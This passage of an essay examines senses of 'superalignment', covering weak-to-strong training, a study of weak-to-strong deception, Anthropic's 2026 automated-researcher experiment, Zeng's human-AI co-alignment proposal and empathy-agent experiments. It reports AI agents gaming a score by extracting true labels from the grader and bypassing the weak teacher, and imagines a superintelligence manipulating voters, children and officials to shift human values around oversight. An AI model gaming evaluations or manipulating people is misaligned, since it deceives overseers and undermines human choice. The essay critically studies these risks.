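Researchers can make progress on weak-to-strong training without making progress on superalignment, and vice versa. A student that closes 90% of the gap on chess puzzles has become better at chess, but neither the student nor its teacher needs to be superhuman. A criminal could also train a small model to recognize which phishing emails fool the most people, then use its labels to train a larger one, and the PGR might be excellent. Conversely, people can supervise a superhuman theorem prover with a proof checker and no weak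 labels. Researchers who found a way to extend such checks to other superhuman work would have made progress on superalignment without using weak-to-strong training.

### Mistakes the teacher can't see

A high PGR can also hide the most important mistakes. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked in *Super(ficial)-alignment* whether a strong student might behave well on cases its weak teacher understands but badly on cases the teacher doesn't, which they call weak-to-strong deception.

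The experiments trained student models to recognize the less harmful of two answers, using labels from weaker models, and then added a second goal that could conflict with the first. In one version, the training directly rewarded the student for leaning towards harmful answers. In a more realistic version, the student also learned from examples of helpful answers, because helpfulness sometimes conflicts with avoiding harm. The students ranged from versions of GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, with some additional tests on larger Llama models.

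The second goal caused some new mistakes, meaning cases that the student had judged correctly when harmlessness was its only goal. Yang and colleagues counted how many of these the strong model should have known and the weak model didn't know. They treated a model as knowing a case if, after training on true labels, it gave the right answer with at least 75% confidence. Their deception score is

$$\text{DS}=\frac{\text{new mistakes known to the strong model but not the weak one}}{\text{all new mistakes}}$$

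If the second goal causes 200 new mistakes and 60 of them are of this kind, the score is 0.3.

In the reward-modeling experiments, all scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2 model. Scores rose as the gap between teacher and student grew. In most cases the student still judged harmlessness better than its teacher, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have called the training a success.

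The score measures where the student's mistakes happen, not why, so "deception" is a strong word for it. Some mistakes would count toward the score by chance. If 30% of all cases were known to the student but not the teacher, mistakes scattered at random would give a score of about 0.3. Yang and colleagues checked for this and found that the score grew faster than the share of such cases as students became stronger. They took this as a sign that stronger models are more inclined to deceive.

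Yang and colleagues' results don't rule out a simpler explanation. A weak model's labels are less confident, or more often wrong, on cases it doesn't know. The student therefore gets weaker training in harmlessness on those cases, and a competing goal can more easily override that training. This could happen without the student knowing anything about its teacher's limits. They acknowledge a similar ambiguity in a separate test without a second goal, where they couldn't distinguish active deception from the effect of wrong labels.

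The danger to a human supervisor is much the same under either explanation, because she can't detect many of the new mistakes. Yang and colleagues tried training only on correct, confident labels, but this did not lower the scores. Putting an intermediate model between teacher and student did, though much of the problem remained.

### Anthropic's experiment of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to improve weak-to-strong training. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on the 2023 paper, were co-authors. The new paper still treated the training as an analogy, and described the "ultimate superalignment problem" as humans supervising much smarter models.

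The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was one with 4 billion. Their main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared what they found. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

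The comparison between those two scores is uneven. The researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively let the agents tune against the test set. Each agent also started with a different suggested direction. Anthropic reports that without those suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human score.

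The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a math task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted true labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected.

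A fairer test applied the agents' methods to tasks that had not been used to develop them. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline on code. The second method tested scored 0.75 on math but made the results on code worse.

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using its own training system. The score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the range of random variation. The technical report identifies the method as one of the top performers, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, so it was not the method that scored 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed in production, and Anthropic's announcement says that it tested the agents' "most effective method." Both accounts are less specific than the technical report, so the production test probably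 shows little about the winning method.

The method that Anthropic tried combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own opinion, and a simplified example shows how it could fail. Suppose the strong model thinks there is an 80% chance that answer A is better, but the teacher, which is right 60% of the time, chooses B. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

$$\frac{0.8\times0.4}{0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.6}\approx0.73,$$

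so the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model has no clear opinion and starts at 50%, the same calculation gives 40%, and the teacher's label stands. Wen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4's base model expressed preferences too weakly to correct many labels. They suspected that they had asked for its opinion in too simple a way, since they had only tried making it choose A or B without reasoning first.

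### What a high PGR is worth

Weak-to-strong training is most defensible as a testbed. Before 2023, most alignment research either addressed superhuman systems through theory and toy problems, or studied people supervising models they could still understand. With two models of different ability, researchers can recreate the gap between supervisor and student while still having the correct answers to check against. They can easily repeat the experiment, vary the size of the gap and try many tasks. When someone points out a difference from the real problem, they can often build it into the next experiment, as Burns and colleagues did when they made the supervisor trivial to imitate. Burns and colleagues also suggested having young schoolchildren supervise the strongest models, to check whether human labels give similar results.

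Failures in the testbed are particularly informative, because if a method can't train a 4-billion-parameter model to avoid a smaller model's mistakes, there is little reason to trust it with a superintelligence. The argument isn't conclusive, since some tasks may become easier as models improve, as the language tests did in 2023. But a researcher whose method fails on current models would at least have to explain why it should work on later ones.

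Success is harder to interpret. A PGR is a share of a gap, so it doesn't show how large the gap was. A teacher at 88%, a student at 89.4% and a ceiling of 90% give a PGR of 0.7, the same as in the earlier example, although the student improved by only 1.4 points instead of 21. The ceiling also isn't a true limit. Guo and colleagues report that their method surpassed training on the full set of correct labels, which would mean a PGR above 1.

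The score also doesn't show which mistakes remain. With a teacher at 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 99%, a PGR of 0.97 means the student is right about 97.8% of the time. Over a million decisions it would make about 22,000 mistakes, which might be scattered and harmless or might be the ones its supervisors would never notice.

Even a perfect score on reward modeling would cover only the first half of RLHF. In the second half, which Burns and colleagues did not study, developers train a language model against the reward model, and the language model may find answers that score highly for the wrong reasons. A high PGR also can't show what a model would do if it had goals of its own and knew that people were testing it.

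With a superintelligence, nobody could calculate a PGR for the work that matters most. The formula needs true labels to train the ceiling model and to grade the student, and people would be relying on weak supervision because they lacked those labels. The nine Claude agents also depended on true labels, since every score they received came from an answer key. Burns and colleagues listed as an open question whether researchers can reliably estimate a student's errors without any labels.

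## Superalignment as mutual adjustment of humans and AI

In 2025, Zeng Yi, who heads the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and his colleagues defined "superalignment" to include change by both humans and AI. Zeng doesn't think people can use their own values as a fixed standard for a superintelligence, and he expects that both sides will have to change. In weak-to-strong training, by contrast, the correct answers stay fixed and researchers measure how close the student model gets to them.

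The goal predates both OpenAI's team and the word "superalignment." In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng (2020) described competing visions for AI, ranging from those centered on humans to those centered on the ecology or the cosmos. He listed "harmonious AI," which aims to optimize symbiosis, alongside Berkeley's "human-compatible AI" and Stanford's "human-centered AI." In January 2023, five months before OpenAI's announcement, Zeng, Lu and Sun (2023) drafted *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, a set of rules for a society that humans would share with intelligent machines.

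Zeng and colleagues changed how they used "superalignment" between two versions of their 2025 paper. The May version, which had "Redefining Superalignment" in its title, called OpenAI's definition "somewhat limited" and redefined superalignment as human-AI co-alignment towards a sustainable symbiotic society. By that definition, getting a superintelligence to follow every human intention perfectly would not achieve superalignment, because the humans would not have adjusted.

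In the June version, Zeng and colleagues dropped the redefinition from the title and called their goal "super co-alignment." The abstract uses "superalignment" for something close to OpenAI's problem, which is keeping systems much smarter than humans aligned with "human (compatible) intentions and values." But they also still use the word for their own proposal. They call mutual adjustment "the Ultimate Superalignment," they call the two halves of their method "external oversight superalignment" and "intrinsic proactive superalignment," and in the conclusion they propose "a redefined superalignment pathway." Within this one paper, the word can refer to the problem, to either half of the proposed solution, or to the final state of harmony.

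The bracketed word "compatible" also matters, because values can be compatible without being shared. A vegetarian and a meat eater can share a kitchen without either converting the other, provided they agree on which pans to use for meat. If compatibility is enough, people may only need to agree on some rules with a superintelligence and can otherwise keep their values. But Zeng and colleagues ask for more, writing that humans need to evolve their values together with AI.

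### The rules for each side

Zeng, Lu and Sun consider today's AI a lifeless tool for processing information, but they say AGI and superintelligence "have life." This is part of how they define the terms, and they don't argue for it at length. The future society they describe has at least nine main forms of life, including artificial animals and plants, people with brain-computer interfaces, and "digital humans," or copies of human minds that run on computers.

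They wrote eleven principles for AGI and superintelligence, another six for humans, and five more that apply to both. The 2025 paper repeats the human and shared lists in full but gives only seven of the eleven AI principles, followed by "etc."

| Who should follow them | Principles | What one of them involves |
|---|---|---|
| AGI and superintelligence | Empathy and altruism; safety; respect for privacy; avoiding bias and misunderstanding of humans; common morality and ethics; constraint mechanisms; existence protection. Only in 2023: nature-inspired humanization; artificial consciousness; artificial emotion; enabling human transformation | AI should equal or surpass humans in empathy and altruism |
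| Humans | Respect for life; empathy; respect for AI's privacy; avoiding bias and discrimination; creators' responsibility; legal adaptation | Humans should not do to AI what they don't want AI to do to them |
| Both | Respecting each other's values, rights and freedom to choose; accepting different kinds of intelligence; cooperating and settling conflicts; building trust in both directions; working towards a lasting symbiosis | Humans and AI should write the society's laws together |

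Two of the duties for humans would restrict options that safety researchers now take for granted. One is respect for life, under which humans should not threaten the survival of AGI or superintelligence as a group for humanity's own benefit, unless its existence poses an extreme existential risk to humans. If superintelligent systems made most people's lives somewhat worse without endangering the species, humanity could not retire all of them, even if nearly everyone wanted to. A court could still end an individual system that broke the law, because the principle of existence protection makes an exception for legal decisions.

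The other principle is respect for AI's privacy, which applies as long as the AI doesn't bring "any actual challenge to human safety." But researchers may have to examine a system's internal workings to find out whether it is dangerous, as OpenAI's team planned to do with automated interpretability. Under this principle, they would seem to need evidence of danger before they could look for it. Zeng, Lu and Sun partly answer this by obliging AI to explain itself where humans are concerned, but people would then depend on explanations from the system they were trying to check.

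### Checks from outside and motives from inside

The 2025 paper is more practical than the principles. Its framework has an external half, in which people and automated tools supervise the AI, and an intrinsic half, in which the AI has its own reasons to treat people well.

In the external half, an automated evaluator looks for misaligned behavior and corrects it. The evaluator has to be interpretable, so that people can see why it flagged a behavior. The AI also must not cross certain red lines, and humans make the final decision. Zeng and colleagues want these checks to keep up with changes in human values, as Puthumanaillam and colleagues do with their continual superalignment.

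Suppose an AI runs a city's water supply. During a drought, it plans to cut off one district for two days. The evaluator flags the plan, shows officials which households would go without water, and suggests rationing across the whole city instead. The officials choose between the two plans. A red line might forbid the AI from ever cutting off a hospital.

In the intrinsic half, the AI would foresee what happens to hospital patients without water and would care about it, so it would not need a rule about hospitals. Zeng and colleagues want to develop this in stages, starting with self-awareness and self-reflection, then theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel), and then empathy. An AI with these abilities would infer what people intend, tell good from evil, and put human well-being first without being told to. The researchers hope this will work in situations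 that the rules don't cover and humans can't supervise.

*Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (Gonier and Adduci, 2023) defends the intrinsic half on its own. It argues that moral decisions require empathy, that researchers neglect empathy in favor of more deductive approaches, and that neuroscience is the right place to look for algorithms. Even if empathy is necessary, it may not be sufficient. For example, a judge who feels for the defendant in front of her may forget the victim, who isn't in the room.

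### What the small agents did

Zeng's group has tried to build simple versions of this empathy. *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022) describes agents on a grid that could detect another agent's mistaken beliefs about danger and step in to help. The 2025 paper cites two more experiments.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, based their test on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their agent moves on a small grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 0.01 for every step. The environment gives no reward for saving a trapped person and no penalty for breaking vats, although the damage is permanent. If the agent walks into a vat, it stays stuck until the episode ends, so it can learn from experience what being trapped is like.

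The agent also learns from a number of imaginary scoring systems, *N* in total, each of which assigns random rewards. For scoring system *i*, the value $Q_i(s,a)$ estimates how much the agent could collect after taking action *a* in state *s*. A free agent can walk to whichever squares pay well, while a stuck one can't, so being stuck is bad under most scoring systems. The agent compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅. Its penalty for side effects is

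$$R_{nse}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\min\big(0,\;Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big)\big|$$

This averages the losses that an action causes and ignores the gains. For empathy, the agent puts itself in the other person's position, $s^{others}$, and asks how much the action would improve matters there:

$$R_{emp}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Q_i(s^{others},a)-Q_i(s^{others},\varnothing)\big)$$

The total reward combines both with the ordinary reward from the environment, $R_{env}$:

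$$R_{total}=\frac{R_{env}-\alpha R_{nse}+\beta R_{emp}}{(\alpha+\beta)/2}$$

This changes the agent's choice. In an example with invented numbers, both weights, α and β, are 10, and smashing a vat has a side-effect penalty of 0.5. If a person is inside and smashing the vat improves her prospects by 6, the total is (−0.01 − 5 + 60)/10, or about 5.5. If the vat is empty, the total is (−0.01 − 5)/10, or about −0.5. So the agent should smash the occupied vat and walk around the empty one.

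This is broadly what happened. On the four maps with a trapped person, the trained agent rescued her in at least 99.5% of the last episodes. On one map it took a longer route to reach her vat without breaking an empty one next to it. On the simplest map without a person, 99.2% of the vats survived. On a more complicated map, 66.6% survived, compared with 49.9% for an agent that had only the ordinary reward.

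On one map, that ordinary agent rescued the person in 98.7% of episodes, although its reward had nothing to do with her. Her vat stood on the shortest path to the goal, so the agent smashed it to save time. On a map where she was off to one side, it never rescued her. Anyone who tested it only on the first map could have concluded that it cared about people.

*Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tried a more emotional form of empathy, using a network of simulated neurons that fire in brief spikes. When agent A is in danger, its "negative emotion" neurons fire and its color changes from green to red. The network learns to link the color red with the firing of these neurons. Later, when agent B turns red, the same neurons fire in A and lower its simulated dopamine, which is part of A's reward. The dopamine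 rises again when B turns green, so A learns to help B.

Helping reduces A's reward from its own task, because each step takes away 1 point. A gets 10 points for reaching its own goal. The researchers could adjust A's empathy by changing how many of its emotion neurons they inhibited. At 95% empathy, A helped in every episode once training had settled. At 70% it helped in five to nine episodes out of ten, at 45% in three to six, and at 10% in none. Zhao and colleagues report that A starts to help once the empathic reward makes up more than 47.3% of the empathic and task rewards combined. If A's own goal earns the full 10 points, the empathic reward has to reach about 9.

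They also ran a game in which three agents shared an area with ten snowdrifts. Whenever one agent cleared a drift, all three received 6 points, but the agent that cleared it lost 4. Fully empathic agents cleared 8.5 drifts on average, compared with 6.7 for agents that learned from shared rewards and 4.3 for a standard learning algorithm. In a third test, a small robot called out "Stop it!" when someone bent another robot's arm. The researchers fed the other robot's joint signals directly into the first robot's network, so it didn't recognize the injury by sight.

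Empathy made the agents easy to exploit. Zhao and colleagues had agent B fake distress half of the time when it was safe. Over ten trials, agent A made 124 useful rescues and 63 pointless ones, and reached its own goal only four times. When A could also check whether B's surroundings were really dangerous, the pointless rescues stopped. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this check worked because the deception was crude.

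Neither experiment removes the need for people to specify values from outside. Tong and colleagues call their agent's alignment autonomous, but they chose α and β, and when they set both to 1, the agent smashed vats to take shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues chose a moral rule, never to remain indifferent to others in distress, and gave empathy extra weight so that the agent would follow it. These motives are intrinsic in that the environment doesn't directly reward good behavior, but they are still part of a reward function that engineers wrote. Tong and colleagues also concede that their mechanism doesn't depend on the agent understanding human morality.

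Both methods also use the agent's own experience to predict someone else's, which works when being stuck is bad for everyone. This may work poorly between a human and a superintelligence. A system that can restore itself from a backup might regard an interruption of its existence as minor, and it would be dangerous if it assumed the same was true for people.

Another problem with Zhao and colleagues' agent is that its reward depends on the signs of distress that reach it. On their grid, it can turn B green only by helping. In the real world, an agent could also stop people from looking unhappy by sedating them, for instance, or it could avoid seeing them. In a mild example from the snowdrift game, fully empathic agents cleared 6.8 drifts instead of 8.5 when they could see only the nine squares around them.

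### The argument for changing human values

The experiments concern how an AI might come to care about people. They don't show that people should change in return. For that, Zeng and colleagues have a separate argument, which can be set out in four steps:

1. People can't reliably supervise a superintelligence, so they can't hold it to human values by external control alone.
2. A superintelligence would revise the conventional human values it started with.
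3. Humans and AI therefore have to shape a new set of values together if they are to live in harmony.
4. If people give AI empathy and good moral judgment early on, these qualities will last, and the AI will be a good partner in shaping the new values.

The claim about supervision has considerable support, as the problem of the million-line program shows, but it undermines part of Zeng and colleagues' plan. If people can't judge what a superintelligence does, their ultimate decision in the external half may be little more than a formality. And if the evaluators make that decision meaningful, people have less reason to give up the values they would otherwise enforce. Zeng and colleagues rely on the intrinsic half to cover whatever supervision misses. However, someone still has to find out whether the empathy is real, and good behavior can be misleading, as with the agent that rescued people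 because they were in its way.

Zeng and colleagues also object to one-sided alignment on moral grounds. They write that imposing human values in one direction cannot accommodate a superintelligence's autonomy. People might owe a superintelligence some freedom even if they could control it perfectly, just as a parent who successfully controls every detail of an adult son's life may still be doing something wrong. But this objection applies only if a superintelligence is a living being with interests, a question Zeng, Lu and Sun settle by definition.

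They also propose a principle of artificial consciousness, under which developers would build AI with increasing levels of consciousness. They argue that a conscious system can make safer decisions because it truly understands what it is doing. Developers who doubt this could avoid the moral problem by trying to build capable systems that aren't conscious, if that is possible.

### Would a superintelligence change its values?

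The prediction that a superintelligence would depart from human values is the weakest part of Zeng and colleagues' argument. They see "no reasonable logic that it should and would stay with conventional human values." This combines a moral judgment with a forecast, and neither follows from the other.

A familiar objection to this forecast is that an agent usually has a reason to keep its goals, because it will stop working towards them if it loses them. Someone devoted to her children would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to them, even if it also made her much smarter. A superintelligence that valued human welfare might protect that value in the same way. The forecast could still be right, since people do change their values as they learn more, but intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that it is.

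The moral case for mutual adjustment rests on the belief that a superintelligence will be good at ethics. Zeng and colleagues write that its cognitive superiority will inevitably give it the capacity to tell good from evil. Zeng, Lu and Sun argued similarly in 2023 that a superintelligence will probably far surpass humans in empathy and altruism, because it surpasses them in all cognitive abilities, including social intelligence.

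A superintelligence would probably be able to tell what people consider evil, but it might not care. Successful con artists are very good at working out what their victims believe and want, and they use this ability to rob them. In Zhao and colleagues' own experiments, the agents learned in the same environment with the same algorithm, but those at 10% empathy looked after only themselves, while those at 95% always helped. The researchers produced this difference just by inhibiting some of the emotion neurons. In this small system at least, altruism depended on a setting that people chose and didn't come with competence.

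People and a superintelligence might also disagree about what counts as an improvement. Zeng and colleagues hope that a superintelligence will learn social morality from people without their biases and selfishness, and that it will identify and eliminate biases in society. Zhao and colleagues mention favoring relatives as one of the biases that empathy can cause. Many parents would say that favoring their own children is part of loving them. If a superintelligence treated this as a bias and made parents care equally about every child on Earth, it would destroy something those parents value.

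### Does a forecast give people a reason to agree?

Even if the forecast is right and a superintelligence will revise the values it got from people, that alone doesn't give people a reason to accept the revision. A man who learns that his neighbor will move the fence between their gardens has a reason to prepare. He might talk to the neighbor, offer a compromise or call a lawyer. But he has no reason to believe the new line is fair unless the neighbor has a good argument for it.

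Zeng and colleagues' answer is mostly practical. They accept that nothing guarantees harmony with a superintelligence, but they think it will have good reasons to live in harmony with people if people manage to design and adopt common values with it. In their view, failure on either side means failure overall, so people should do their best to make superintelligence friendly and must also prepare themselves and the next generation to adapt.

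This is a reasonable case for being willing to negotiate, but its force depends on how much power people still have. If they can switch the AI off, they can insist on their own values and may need to concede little. If they can't, the AI doesn't need their agreement, and only its goodwill protects them. Joint shaping would matter most as a bargain somewhere between these extremes, or if a friendly superintelligence chose it out of respect for people.

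In the undated slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng writes that getting AI to align with humans is easier than getting humans to align with the future. He argues that AI that can evolve itself adapts easily, while human minds change slowly.

A simple model shows what could follow. Put the human position on some disputed question at 0 and the AI's position at 1. Each year, people move a share *p* of the remaining distance towards the AI, and the AI moves a share *q* towards them. Their positions approach each other at

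$$\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

If people start at 0 and move 1% a year, while the AI starts at 1 and moves 9%, they meet at 0.1, close to where people started. Human slowness therefore need not be a problem, because the AI can do most of the adjusting. But if the AI doesn't move at all, *q* is 0 and the meeting point is 1, the AI's exact position. People would take a long time to get there, but the result would still be perfect agreement. The outcome depends on how willing the AI is to move, which can't be inferred from its ability to adapt.

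Zeng, Lu and Sun give another reason for people to change, which doesn't depend on a bargain. They suggest that if humans can't live in harmony with existing forms of life, new and more intelligent ones are less likely to live in harmony with humans. They add that the data people provide, and the way they coexist with nature, will shape how a superintelligence treats them. An AI that learned from how humans treat chickens might conclude that a stronger species owes little to a weaker one. This would add to the reasons many people already see for treating animals better. But if a superintelligence revises what it learned from humans, it might also reject their bad example.

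### Will early lessons last?

The same difficulty affects the hope that early empathy will last. Zeng and colleagues expect a superintelligence to be able and willing to rewrite the human-centered values it inherited, and they also expect the empathy people gave it to survive. Both can happen, but Zeng and colleagues have to explain why the superintelligence wouldn't rewrite its empathy too.

One possible explanation is that empathy is more basic than the values that change. A woman who grew up in a kind family may abandon her parents' religion and politics but remain kind, and her kindness may even be why she changed her mind. An AI might likewise revise some human rules because it cared about those the rules harmed. But people also lose their kindness through power, isolation or bad company, and nobody knows which kind of change is more likely in a machine that can redesign itself.

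The experiments can't show whether empathy lasts, because Tong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues measured how their agents behaved after training on small grids. To test this, researchers would have to train an empathic agent for a long time on goals that reward selfishness and see whether it still helped. A harder version would let the agent change its own reward. An agent that loses points on every rescue because of its empathy could then avoid that loss by removing empathy from its reward.

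### An AI that changes people's minds

If alignment means that human and AI values match, an AI can achieve it by changing the humans. A superintelligence might believe that deleting an AI is as bad as killing a person, while most people disagree. It could publish its arguments, debate its critics and convince the public over twenty years. It could also send every voter messages that exploit their loneliness, or say nothing to adults and teach its view to every child who uses it for homework. In each case, people and the AI end up agreeing.

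Most people would accept the open debate and object to the other two methods. So a test of co-alignment has to consider how people came to agree, as well as whether the values match. Zeng, Lu and Sun's shared principles provide part of what is needed. They call for respect for people's right to make autonomous choices, and they forbid an intelligent being to "fool" another or take away its choices because the other is less intelligent. The more intelligent side should also find ways to communicate that suit the other's level, and both should keep "an appropriate degree of transparency."

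These rules exclude the manipulative messages fairly clearly, but the homework case is harder. A tutor who shows a pupil the evidence for only one side hasn't told her anything false, and she may feel that she reached her conclusion freely. If the tutor were superintelligent, even the adults might not notice what was missing. A stricter rule could require that people hear the opposing case from a source the AI doesn't control, and that they keep the power to change their minds later. Without some such rule, an AI that talked people out of their values could count as aligned simply because it succeeded.

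This also weakens the safeguard of giving officials the final say on the AI's proposals. The AI doesn't need to overrule them if it can influence what they want beforehand. They would willingly sign the law on deleting AI systems, no red line would be crossed, and no automated check on the AI's obedience would detect a problem.

### Joint shaping and the last word

Even without manipulation, it isn't obvious how people can make the final decision on values they are supposed to shape jointly with AI. Suppose the superintelligence proposes a law against deleting any AI without a trial, and 70% of people still oppose it after a fair debate. If humans make the final decision, the law fails. But Zeng, Lu and Sun write that AI should participate in developing a society's laws, and that humans and AI should reconcile conflicting interests on the basis of empathy and altruism. They don't say what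 happens if both sides sincerely try this and still disagree.

One way to combine the two ideas is to let AI propose and argue while people keep a veto. Co-alignment would then resemble a government that consults experts, and people would change their values only when the arguments persuaded them. This reading is safer but much less mutual than "symbiosis" suggests, because AI would have to accept decisions it considered wrong and people would not.

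Another way is to separate them in time. Zeng and colleagues say that the symbiotic values apply only to AI at the level of AGI or superintelligence, because less capable systems couldn't help design them. People could decide alone until then and share power afterwards. But the external half of the framework, which includes human ultimate decision, also applies to superintelligence. A handover would also need a test for when AI was ready, which people would have to apply to systems becoming too capable for them to judge.

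Yamakawa and Endo (2025), in *Emergent Machine Ethics*, describe AI safety as a choice between a "Control Paradigm," which keeps AI under human control, and a "Symbiosis Paradigm," which aims for an egalitarian relationship. They study norms that different intelligences form for themselves. Zeng and colleagues try to keep both control and symbiosis, which makes their proposal less consistent but probably less dangerous, since an equal relationship has no obvious place for a human veto.

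By contrast, Carnevale, Lombardi and Lisi (2024), in *A Human-Centred Approach to Symbiotic AI*, question the ethical and conceptual foundations of "symbiotic AI" and want to restore human-centeredness in its governance. They wrote before the co-alignment paper and don't address it. The name does need some scrutiny, since symbiosis in biology can include a tapeworm's relationship with its host. Calling a relationship symbiotic therefore doesn't show that it is good for both sides.

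In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Xia Yonghong makes the idea more demanding by proposing to replace value alignment with "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition. Mutual benefit would rule out parasitic relationships like the tapeworm's. Applied to the law on deleting AI, it would require the new arrangement to leave both people and the AI better off. But people who had adopted the AI's values might judge their situation very differently than they would have before, so whether the arrangement meets this requirement could depend on which judgment counts.

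## How the senses are mixed in research, policy and journalism

Readers who see that a laboratory "works on superalignment" can rarely ask which sense is meant. They supply a meaning themselves, often the first one they met, and may switch to another two sentences later. If they then draw a conclusion, they risk equivocation, in which an argument fails because a word changes meaning between its premises. This can happen with company news, research abstracts or comparisons between institutions.

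### From a closed team to an abandoned problem

The simplest case runs as follows:

1. OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in May 2024.
2. Superalignment is the problem of aligning AI systems that are much smarter than people.
3. So OpenAI gave up on aligning AI systems that are much smarter than people.

Both premises are true, but they don't support the conclusion, because "superalignment" refers to a team in the first and a problem in the second. A company that closes the team and moves its researchers to other groups may still work on the problem.

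The conclusion may not follow, because other people at OpenAI may have kept working on the problem after the team had gone. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. In a post in September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested building automated AI researchers that would work on alignment and improve step by step while people stayed involved, as Singh reported in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* for the Indian newspaper Business Standard. This closely resembles the team's original plan. A chief scientist can describe a plan without giving anyone the chips to carry it out, so his post is better evidence that the idea survived at OpenAI than that much work goes into it.

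It takes much less evidence to conclude that OpenAI made the problem a lower priority. The company closed the group it had called its chief bet on the problem, and Leike complained about its priorities as he left. This argument doesn't depend on the word "superalignment". To establish the stronger claim, a reporter would have to find out how many people at OpenAI worked on much smarter systems, and with how much computing power, before and after May 2024.

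Work on the problem continued after the team ended, so it would be a larger mistake to conclude that the whole field gave up. In June 2024, the month after the team ended, Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence Inc. with the investor Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. Jonker and McGrath quote the company's only aim as "building safe superintelligence." Two years later, researchers from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute joined with the startup Timaeus to form a nonprofit called Sequent. According to *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026), Sequent will look for techniques that give people more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems. Its founders started it because they think "alignment is not on track."

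The ambiguity can also help a company. Suppose a critic says that OpenAI shut down Superalignment, and a spokesperson replies that superalignment research continues across the company. Both statements could be true, but the reply doesn't address the critic's complaint if she was worried that no group with its own leaders and deadline was still responsible for the problem. The dispute over the 20% pledge was similar, because critics looked at the team's chips while OpenAI looked at the whole company's.

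### From a higher score to a safer superintelligence

In research, the change of meaning usually involves the method:

1. A new technique improves superalignment, because it raises the PGR from 0.5 to 0.8.
2. Superalignment is the problem of aligning AI systems that are much smarter than people.
3. So the technique brings people closer to aligning such systems.

In the first premise, "superalignment" means weak-to-strong training, which is the only thing the PGR measures, while in the second it means the problem of aligning a superintelligence. To connect them, a researcher would have to add the premise that whatever raised the PGR would also help people supervise a superintelligence. A method that raises the PGR may well be worth testing for that purpose, but nobody should claim that it works before someone has done the test.

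Burns and colleagues were aware of this gap. They advised researchers to list the assumptions behind each result and check how much the result changes when the assumptions do. They also wanted researchers to update their tests and recheck old findings as they learned more about future models. If a method keeps working as the experiments become more like the real problem, the missing premise becomes more plausible.

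Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can currently test alignment techniques reliably only on models weaker than humans, where people can judge whether a technique worked. Misaligned models are often easy to catch today because they write out their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. A technique that passes these tests may fail on a model that does neither.

Theory also gives a reason for caution. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes a simplified problem in which the right answer depends on a single hidden direction in the data. Earlier work had shown that a student model can fail to learn when it starts from random settings. Pretraining gives the student a rough estimate of the direction, which the weak teacher's labels can then improve. But the improvement levels off at a point that depends on the teacher's bias.

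The paper also reports tests on hundreds of snapshots of language models, saved at different stages of pretraining. The ability to outperform a weak teacher emerged during pretraining, in what the paper calls a phase transition. A PGR therefore describes a particular teacher and a particular student with a particular amount of pretraining. To apply the result to a superintelligence, people would have to know that its pretraining had given it a rough idea of what they want and that their own biases wouldn't stop the improvement too early, and a better score on chess puzzles doesn't establish either.

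The abstract of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* contains a mild version of this argument. The paper's classifier, which predicts whether a strong model can answer a question, also works on other tasks and difficulty levels, "which indicates selective W2SG can help superalignment." ("W2SG" means weak-to-strong generalization.) If "superalignment" means the problem, the claim is much more interesting, but it needs the added premise that such a classifier would work on questions no human can answer. This would be hard to check, since someone has to know the right answers to notice when the classifier is wrong. If the word means the method, the claim is well supported but nearly trivial, because it means little more than that a weak-to-strong method can help weak-to-strong training.

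"Can help" is a cautious phrase, and the paper doesn't claim to have solved anything. But a funder who counted papers that "help superalignment" could end up with a long list of successes on small models without knowing how many are relevant to a superintelligence.

### From a shared word to a shared goal

The third argument compares institutions:

1. OpenAI's team worked on superalignment.
2. The Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment works on superalignment.
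3. So the two have had the same goal.

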